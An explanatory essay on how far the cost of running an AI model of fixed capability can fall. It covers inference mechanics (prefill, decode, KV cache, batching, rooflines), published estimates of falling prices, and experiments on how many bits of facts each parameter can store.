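# How much further the cost of running an AI model of given capability can fall

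## What determines the cost of running a model?

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply or a step taken by an AI agent. It uses chips, electricity and time. For large language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, the price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year. How much further it can fall depends on what the money pays for and which of those expenses can't fall below a certain level.

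Fixed capability means a stated level of performance, usually a benchmark score, at which costs are compared over time. Headroom is the factor by which the cost of reaching that level could still fall before it reaches a limit. If a task costs a dollar today and no method could bring it below a cent, the headroom is 100.

How much further the cost can fall matters because the number of AI workers that can run at once is roughly the number of AI chips divided by the share of a chip each worker uses. If the chip time needed for a given capability fell tenfold, the same chips could run ten times as many workers at that level.

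### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that store what it has learned. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the vector by large matrices of weights.

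The other part of a layer is attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. Attention needs two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which determines how much weight that token gets, and a value, which carries the information it contributes. Neither changes once the model has computed it, so the serving software keeps both in memory, in the key-value cache (KV cache), instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token of context, and each conversation has its own.

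Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the input. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the hardware can process its tokens in parallel. In decode, the model writes the output, normally one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token question therefore takes one large pass through the model for the question and about a thousand small passes for the answer. The two phases require about the same amount of arithmetic in this example, but their costs differ because of how they use memory.

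### The cost identity

The cost of a task splits into three factors:

**cost per task = tokens per task × resources per token × price per unit of resource**

Tokens per task counts everything the model reads and writes to reach an answer, including reasoning the user never sees. Resources per token are most simply measured in chip-seconds. They depend on the number of parameters in the model, the number of bits each parameter takes, the share of parameters each token uses, the number of tokens produced per pass, and the amount of stored context that attention has to read. The price per unit is the cost of a chip-second, including the chip, the building and the electricity.

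This is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict how far any factor will fall. It is useful for tracking savings, because any saving must appear in one of the three factors, and a saving in one can raise another. For instance, a smaller model is cheaper per token, but if it needs three times as many tokens to get the same answer, most of the saving may be lost.

### Arithmetic per token

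Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight in the matrix. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP for every weight it passes through. *Inference Arithmetic*, an online explainer, works this out for Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 69.35 billion weights in its matrices. Reading a 1,024-token prompt takes 2 × 1,024 × 69.35 billion, or about 142 trillion, FLOP. The small operations between the matrix multiplications add roughly one part in 8,000 to this total.

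In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the rule applies to the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 700 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Processing a token therefore takes about 74 billion FLOP, around half of what Llama 70B needs, although DeepSeek-V3 has ten times as many parameters.

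Attention requires additional arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts it at 4 FLOP per token of context for each layer and each unit of the attention heads' combined width. Llama 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its attention arithmetic equals its weight arithmetic at a context of about 53,000 tokens. The 2-FLOP rule therefore applies only to short and medium contexts.

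### Why decode is limited by memory

Decode is usually limited by how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, rather than by arithmetic. An AI chip (in most cases a GPU) stores the weights in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor and has to move them into the processor to use them. It must do this again on every pass because the processor's own cache is too small to hold them. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory but only 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, according to NVIDIA (2022).

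The roofline model is the standard way to reason about how long a pass takes. A pass takes at least as long as its memory traffic divided by the chip's memory bandwidth, and at least as long as its arithmetic divided by the chip's arithmetic speed. If data movement and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the pass takes the longer of these two times. It is called memory-bound if the memory time is longer and compute-bound if the arithmetic time is longer.

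NVIDIA lists the H100, for example, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a 16-bit arithmetic speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. The arithmetic speed assumes matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work. With ordinary dense matrices, the chip reaches half that speed, or about 990 trillion FLOP per second.

A dense model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, has 16 gigabytes of weights, which take 4.8 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion FLOP, which takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are busy for about one three-hundredth of the time.

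Batching fixes most of this. If a second user's token goes through in the same pass, the weights that have just arrived from memory serve both tokens, the pass still takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the cost per token halves. That continues until the arithmetic also takes 4.8 milliseconds, which happens at a batch of about 295 tokens. Beyond that point, as Erdil notes, a bigger batch slows every user down and saves nothing per token. In general:

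**critical batch = (bytes per weight × FLOP per second) ÷ (2 × bytes of bandwidth per second)**

The size of a dense model cancels out, so the critical batch depends only on the chip and the number format. The current generation of NVIDIA chips, Rubin, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, compares with the H100 like this:

| Chip and number format | Dense arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Critical batch, dense model |
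|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | about 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | about 295 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | about 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | about 456 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | about 456 |

NVIDIA cut Rubin's official bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in autumn 2026 but did not change the arithmetic speed, as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported. Older pages therefore list the higher bandwidth. At the older figure, the critical batch at 8 bits would have been about 398.

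Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches than dense models. Different tokens go to different experts, so a pass over even a modest batch has to read nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32 at random, a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96% of the experts. The arithmetic for each token still uses only that token's active parameters. In *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope gives a rule of thumb that the critical batch is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek and gets two to three thousand tokens, but the parameter counts quoted in the same lecture give a ratio of about 19 and a batch of about 5,700.

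A provider with enough steady demand can fill such batches without making requests wait long. Pope compares the passes to trains that leave on a schedule, about every 20 milliseconds, carrying whichever requests are ready. The interval is roughly the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once, which is about 15 milliseconds on Rubin. Batches of 2,000 then produce about 128,000 tokens per second, so the provider needs that much steady demand to fill them. A request waits at most about 20 milliseconds for its pass to begin.

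In tests on models from 8 to 671 billion parameters, *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that prefill kept the processors busy while using only 20 to 30% of memory bandwidth, and found the reverse for decode. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a decode job with a batch of 64 on NVIDIA's H20 chip that uses 80% of the bandwidth but only 12% of the arithmetic capacity. Better software could not raise the arithmetic use much, because the job does too little arithmetic for each byte it moves. However, whether compute or memory is the limit depends more on how many tokens share each read of the weights than on the phase. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports that prefill becomes more memory-bound when a prompt is as short as 64 tokens, and decode becomes more compute-bound at large batches.

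Batching doesn't let requests share reads of the KV cache, because each request has its own. Cache traffic therefore grows in proportion to batch size, and at long contexts decode can remain memory-bound at any batch size. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) estimates that, with full attention, reading the cache takes 73% of decode time for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 86% for Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B on tasks with contexts of up to 244,000 tokens. These are roofline estimates for relatively small models, and designs for large-scale serving do more to limit cache use, but agents that work for hours build up contexts of this length.

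### Cost against speed

Running a batch of the critical size seems cheapest, but users also care how fast their own answers arrive, and faster answers cost more to serve. Erdil, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, built a model of this trade-off. For a given language model and chip, it finds the cheapest way to serve tokens at each speed.

Splitting a model over several chips makes it faster, since each chip reads and multiplies only its own part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their partial results, typically four times per layer. The time per token becomes:

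**time per token = network and start-up time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ total arithmetic speed)**

The second part is the roofline again, with its two constraints of memory bandwidth and arithmetic. The first part contains the other two constraints, network latency and network bandwidth. Network latency is the fixed delay of each exchange between chips, regardless of how much data it carries. Network bandwidth limits how fast the data moves, and the amount of data grows with the batch size.

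Latency limits how much a provider can speed up a model by adding chips. Erdil assumes that each exchange between H100s takes 6.8 microseconds to start, plus 4 more to launch the computation. A model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per pass, so these delays total about 3.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to move the weights, and adding chips makes them longer. Without latency, a provider could use eight times as many chips to get four times the speed at twice the cost per token, and could repeat this indefinitely.

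In a simplified version of the model, with latency but unlimited network bandwidth, chips at the fastest possible setting spend two thirds of their time on network delay and one third on useful work, so the fastest token costs only about three times as much as the cheapest. For real providers, cost rises much more steeply with speed, which Erdil attributes to limited network bandwidth. To serve tokens quickly, providers have to keep the traffic between chips small, which requires batches below the critical size, so fewer tokens share the cost of each reading of the weights.

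With H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit weights and a small draft model to speed up decoding, Erdil's full model puts a good compromise between speed and cost for Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens per second per user. This takes 7 chips and a batch of 136, and costs $0.27 per million tokens. In the cost identity, a token takes about 0.0005 chip-seconds and a chip-second costs about $0.00056, so a task of 10,000 output tokens costs roughly a quarter of a cent. The highest speed Erdil's model allows is 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips serving a single request, which costs about $70 per million tokens at the same rental price. Nobody would run a service at that speed, but it shows how steeply the cost rises near the limit.

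DeepSeek-V3 better shows how much further costs could fall. At a setting that balances cost against speed, it generates 116 tokens per second and costs $1.10 per million tokens. The arithmetic alone would cost about $0.03, on Erdil's assumptions about sustained chip speed. Most of the cost therefore comes from the memory and network traffic needed to generate tokens that quickly, and customers willing to wait could in principle avoid much of it.

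The same reasoning explains why providers charge less for input than for output. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of the available arithmetic capacity when generating output (decoding) at practical speeds with 16-bit weights, and assumes 50% or more when processing input (prefill). Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o when Erdil checked.

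The physical part of Erdil's model has no parameters fitted to market data, yet even the simplified version gave speeds within about a factor of two of the best available for two Llama models in 2024. It also implies that a dense model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's published latencies for three sizes of its PaLM model follow this rule closely, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, since several effects left out of the derivation seem to cancel. The dollar figures are for H100s in groups of eight. They are now dated because NVIDIA links 72 chips in a rack with faster connections, but the four constraints still apply.

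### Price and cost

Cost is what a provider spends to produce a token, price is what a customer pays, and the two can change independently. Erdil found that prices for the open-weight Llama models, which many companies compete to sell, were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A company that is the only seller of its model has more freedom to charge above cost. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that some coding tools offer a fast mode at six times the price for two and a half times the speed. An outsider can't tell how much of the price difference comes from smaller batches and how much is margin. Chip rental is itself a price that includes the profits of the cloud company and the chip maker.

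Even careful cost figures depend on the speed and software used to serve the model. Citing April 2026 benchmarks by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA gives a cost of $0.09 per million tokens for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on an H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200. Only part of this 4.5-fold difference comes from the chip, because the H100 figure is for 66 tokens per second per user and the B200 figure is for 55, and the two chips ran different serving software.

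### Three kinds of limit

Claims that the cost cannot fall further come in three strengths. One is a proved bound, which follows from a theorem or a counting argument. For example, a memory of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so a model whose weights take up *n* bits cannot store more than *n* bits of arbitrary facts, however it is trained. The only way around this limit is to store the facts outside the weights.

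A fitted trend is a pattern in measurements that someone extends beyond the measured range. The square-root rule for speed is largely a fitted trend, even though it has a derivation, and a new network design could break it.

Engineering obstacles come from the equipment now in use, and people regularly remove them, at a price. The memory bottleneck in decode is an example. The chip company Groq keeps the weights in memory on the processor itself, which gives a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for the H100. Erdil found that Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA chips. But each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them.

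A limit can also be exact for one model but do little to limit the cost of a fixed capability. A dense model with ordinary matrix multiplication uses exactly two FLOP per weight, but a model a tenth of the size may reach the same score. Batching makes a token on an H100 up to about 300 times cheaper than serving one user at a time, but large providers achieved most of that saving long ago. Any further savings should therefore be measured from what a well-run service pays now.

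## How fast has the cost of a given capability fallen?

Outsiders can rarely see what a provider spends on a token, so nearly all measurements of falling cost use prices instead. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They differ in whether they use prices per token or per finished task, whether they track the cheapest model or the whole market, which level of capability they hold fixed, and which months they cover.

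### Price per token

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) picked scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. For each score, they tracked the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that could match it and fitted an exponential trend. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

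The slowest fall in Cottier and colleagues' data is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Matching that score cost $2 per million tokens in March 2023 and 7 cents in October 2024. The fastest fall is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released within seven months. The last of these, Microsoft's small Phi 4, cost 12 cents per million tokens when the next cheapest cost $2.19. The price fell about 60-fold over the seven months, mostly because of Phi 4, and the 900-fold annual figure extrapolates that fall to a full year. Cottier and colleagues warn that the fastest falls were recent and may not persist.

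Price per token also leaves out the number of tokens used per task, which is high for reasoning models because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

### Price per benchmark run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for that model. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software). Each price change counts as a new data point, which gives 138 points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified. On each benchmark they ran the regression

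**log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score.

The paper's main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. In that sample, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9) and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (0.7 to 32). The paper summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, though the interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include no fall at all. With every model included, the rates drop to 3.8-, 7.0- and 1.6-fold a year, respectively.

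Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are so far below 900. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the first year or so of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier's team.

They also try to separate technical progress from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, they use only open-weight models, because competition should keep those models' prices close to cost. Among these models, the price of a given level of performance fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. They then divide by 1.43 to account for hardware prices, which they assume fall 30% a year. This leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so they estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost about threefold a year. (The Epoch AI page they cite has hardware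 performance per dollar rising 30% a year, which would make the factor 1.3 and the remainder about 3.5.) "Algorithmic" here covers better training data, distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs), mixture-of-experts designs and anything else that isn't hardware or margin.

The threefold figure depends heavily on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after the hardware adjustment no progress remains. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers have other aims, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't test. That is plausible, and someone who wants the cheapest way to do a job can ignore models that are bad value. But filtering out those models also favours models that were trained for the test.

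Even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because successive record-holders were larger and produced longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending per run.

### The 13-fold estimate

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises a longer study by Emberson and Roodman. The study looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Like Gundlach's team, Emberson and Roodman count the tokens each model uses. The price of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

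Roodman and Bye's leading example is a 725-fold fall in just under 18 months. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but they probably mean o3-mini, a smaller model in the same series, because OpenAI released o3-mini on that date and the full o3 in April.

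The size of the fall also depends on the end date. On 30 July 2026, just under 18 months after the starting date, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The example almost certainly uses the new price, at which $0.0004 buys about 330 output tokens. At the old price, it would have bought only 67, hardly enough to work through a PhD-level question. Without the cut, the cost would still have fallen about 145-fold.

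In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributes that last fivefold price cut to efficiency gains. It quantifies two recent ones: rewriting low-level code lowered serving cost by 20%, and token generation became 15% more efficient. Even if these gains are independent, together they reduce the cost by only about 30%. The rest of the price cut must have come from earlier savings that OpenAI hadn't passed on, other savings it didn't quantify, or a lower margin.

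### A price index for the whole market

The hedonic index is a standard way for economists to track the price of products that keep improving. It estimates how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds one for language models from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The regression is log(price per token) = α + β × capability + an effect for each month, and the month effects give the index.

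From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (0.51 a year in logs, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The prices of models already on sale hardly changed (0.07 a year in logs). Almost all of the fall came from new models entering at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed.

| Estimate | What is priced | Models followed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
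| Cottier and colleagues | Million tokens | Cheapest at each score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | Those that no earlier model beat | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark question | Cheapest at each score | About 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Million tokens | All with prices and scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

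Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index counts every listing equally, including many that few people use. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year with every model counted equally and over 20-fold when weighted by tokens. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the headline figure understates how fast prices fell for the models people actually bought.

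This can't be the full explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Those levels were the median and the upper quartile for January 2025, so they were fairly undemanding by 2026. Zhu's period also probably ends too early to include the Luna price cut. Zhu's data aren't enough to determine the price of a finished task, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and the token counts all date from the summer of 2026.

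The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds different timing: quality for the price improved rapidly during 2024 but barely improved in the year to late 2025, when Zhu finds the entire decline. I wouldn't read much into a pause of a few months in either series.

### Benchmark training and subsidies

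If developers train models on material close to the test questions, scores rise faster than underlying ability, and capability looks cheaper than it is. To check for this, Zhu tested whether the benchmarks that link older and newer models behave differently for different generations. Six of the nine he could test did, which is consistent with leaked questions but doesn't prove a leak. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the estimated fall in cost from 2.4-fold a year to 1.5-fold when he took the capability estimates at face value.

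Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises a related worry, that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. But *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that costs fell equally fast on WeirdML, a less prominent coding benchmark that developers have less reason to target. Such estimates are imprecise, though. For a second coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, the post's three ways of fitting a line to the same data give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or falls of about 30-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold a year.

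Investors may also be subsidizing prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices comes from subsidies. But a constant subsidy would lower prices without changing how fast they fall, so subsidies can explain the trend only if they keep growing relative to cost. Subsidies are also less likely for open-weight models, because many companies host them, and prices for those models still fell by a factor of nearly five a year in Gundlach's main sample.

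### What customers paid in 2026

Indexes of actual spending fell steeply in 2026. A volume-weighted index of token prices from Silicon Data, a market-data company, fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October (Phillips, *The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026) and was $0.89 in early November (CFi.CN, *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升*, 2026). An index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, from the corporate-spending platform Ramp, fell 48% from its February peak. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, the average price fell 83% between early January and mid-November while paid use rose 44-fold (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026).

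None of these indexes holds capability fixed. A customer who switches to a weaker model pays less per token even if no capability has become cheaper. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's economist attributes the decline to both price cuts and customers switching to simpler models. Agents add to the decline because they reread the same stored context many times, and providers charge much less for cached tokens.

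Cheaper hardware doesn't explain the drop either. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rental prices rose over the year while token prices fell. List prices can also be temporary. The developer Simon Willison noted that when Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models, it scheduled their prices to double on 1 December.

### Why the fall slows as a capability ages

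Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The reason for this slowdown matters a great deal for how much further the price can fall.

They suggest that the first companies to reach a level of capability can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek priced its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, and Du takes the gap as a sign of market power. The gap alone doesn't establish that, since R1 may also have been much cheaper to run, but a 96% difference is large enough for both to have contributed. If premiums explain the faster early decline in prices, the underlying cost never fell 75-fold a year, and the later, slower rate is the better guide to technical progress.

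The alternative explanation is that developers make the easy savings first. A new capability usually appears in a large, inefficient model, and a much smaller one can soon match it, which leaves less waste to remove. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, not much more than cheaper hardware would produce. Prices also fell faster at higher scores among open-weight models. Those prices include little premium that competition could remove, so shrinking premiums are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

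Old capabilities may also stop getting cheaper because nobody is trying to make them cheaper. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the cheapest model in October 2024 that at least matched GPT-3's 44% on MMLU scored 75%, so its price was that of a much better model. A company could perhaps have served a model with only GPT-3's ability for less, but there was no market for one.

The trends therefore set no firm limit on how much further the cost can fall. Roodman and Bye's two figures imply that the quarterly fall, measured in logs, is shrinking. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion every year, the cost of a two-year-old capability will fall only about another 20-fold. If it instead shrinks in inverse proportion to time, which fits the two figures equally well, the total fall has no limit.

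A fast fall in cost can also mean that the fall will end soon. If cost could drop only another 100-fold, a 13-fold annual fall would reach that limit in less than two years, and a threefold annual fall would reach it in a little over four. Epoch AI expects one such limit to be a minimum number of parameters, below which a model is too small for general agentic work however well its developers distil it. Price data can't show where that minimum is, because it depends on how much a model has to store and compute.

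## How many parameters does stored knowledge require?

A model needs some minimum number of parameters partly because much of what it knows can't be worked out from anything else. A model that has learned to multiply can produce any product without storing a table of them, but it can't calculate the year a particular university opened, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and storing a thousand unrelated years takes about 9,000 bits.

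*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes procedural abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, from factual knowledge of separate items, such as founding years. Better training can fit procedural abilities into fewer parameters, but factual knowledge provably needs at least one bit of weights for each bit of facts (the counting bound). Experiments show how close trained models come to this limit.

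### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who wrote the probes paper) used facts about invented people to measure how much knowledge models store. A program drew each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one person's details takes log₂ of that number, or 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The program then wrote short biographies in varied sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only these biographies.

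Because the facts are random, a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them. The training loss shows how much. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text, so in base 2 it is the number of bits the model is still missing. Guessing one university out of 300 takes 8.2 bits. If the model gives the right one a probability of one half, it is missing 1 bit and must have stored the other 7.2. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss over the tokens that carry facts and ignore the rest of the sentence. For *N* people whose names come from *N*₀ possible ones,

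**stored bits = N × (log₂ N₀ − loss on the name) + N × (47.6 − loss on the facts)**

They also prove that, apart from small terms, a model needs at least this many bits in its weights to reach a given loss on such random data.

The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, even if the wording varied, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1. The models' depth and width made little difference to how much they stored. The models could also use what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they recited the biographies.

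Rounding the finished models' weights from 16 bits to 8 cost no measurable knowledge. At 8 bits, the models therefore use a quarter of the proved maximum, and better storage could shrink the memory for a fixed set of facts at most fourfold. (Rounding to 4 bits with a standard tool cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.)

Mixture-of-experts models stored facts almost as well as dense ones. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but a dense model stored 1.3 times as much per total parameter, or 1.5 times as much when each fact appeared 100 times in training. Developers can therefore increase a model's capacity for facts without adding much computation per token.

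Models trained on ordinary data probably store much less than these figures. When seven eighths of the training text described other random people, too many for the model to learn, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold, with each useful fact appearing 100 times in training. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, limited the drop to twofold. Highly repetitive filler did not reduce capacity.

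### Why other measurements differ

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that small language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They measured memorisation as the number of bits a trained model saves in describing the sequences. This number grew with the dataset until it levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

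Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts about people, although their models also have to learn the sentences in which those facts appear. Morris and colleagues count everything the model retains about strings that have no grammar or meaning, and the model sees the start of each string as a cue. The figure from Morris and colleagues is closer to the raw storage of the weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter is closer to what a model can hold as facts that someone can ask about. Neither figure is an upper limit, since training may fail to find the best arrangement of the weights.

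The result also varies with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment, in which another family of transformers memorised random labels.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported what looks like a far better result. They searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact and extensive tuning. The facts had the form (Paris, capital of, France). The width the model needed, meaning the length of its vectors, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts *N*:

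**width ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 81) − 10.1**

A model with a width of about 19 was enough to store 49,920 facts, with only 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers. But the model also needs a vector for each of the 16,640 entities, and these vectors make up 99% of its parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits and the whole model has about 320,000 parameters, so it stores roughly 2.2 bits per parameter. Across the six largest datasets, this figure was between 2.04 and 2.19 and seemed to be levelling off. These findings support Allen-Zhu and Li's result with a different method and much longer training, though only on tiny models.

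In theory, a model could store facts in far fewer parameters, but not in far less memory. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorise *N* facts using a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of *N*. By the counting argument, storing a million random yes-or-no facts in about a thousand parameters would require about a thousand bits per parameter. Cost depends on the total number of bits, so using fewer parameters in this way would not reduce it.

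Basareh and colleagues' models needed less width, and so less memory, when some facts followed from others, for example when every relation also held in reverse.

### The cost of holding a trillion bits

A trillion bits is enough to store 21 billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, without the names. Storing that many bits takes 500 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or about 280 billion at 3.6 bits.

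| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Random facts in varied sentences | about 2 | 500 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Random facts in varied sentences | about 1 | 1 trillion |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | about 3.6 | 280 billion |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts, one token per entity | 2.04 to 2.19 | 460 to 490 billion |
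| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.3 trillion |

Stored at 8 bits each, 500 billion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on seven H100s. Those chips take about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters once. If the model is a mixture of experts and each pass processes 2,000 tokens, the reading costs about 4 cents per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. A large store of facts therefore sets a firm minimum on the number of chips, but a provider with many users can spread the cost of reading it over many tokens.

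### Has factual storage improved over time?

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, tests whether newer models hold more facts than older ones of the same size. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from famous facts to very obscure ones. Of these, 557 come from the public database Wikidata, and many of those ask for a founding year. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and a piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. A language model wrote most of the rest.

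Six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and questions that none of them answers correctly go into a seventh tier. A model's score is its share of correct answers in each tier, averaged over the tiers. Li now scores models on 1,311 of the questions, after removing those with ambiguous names or labels.

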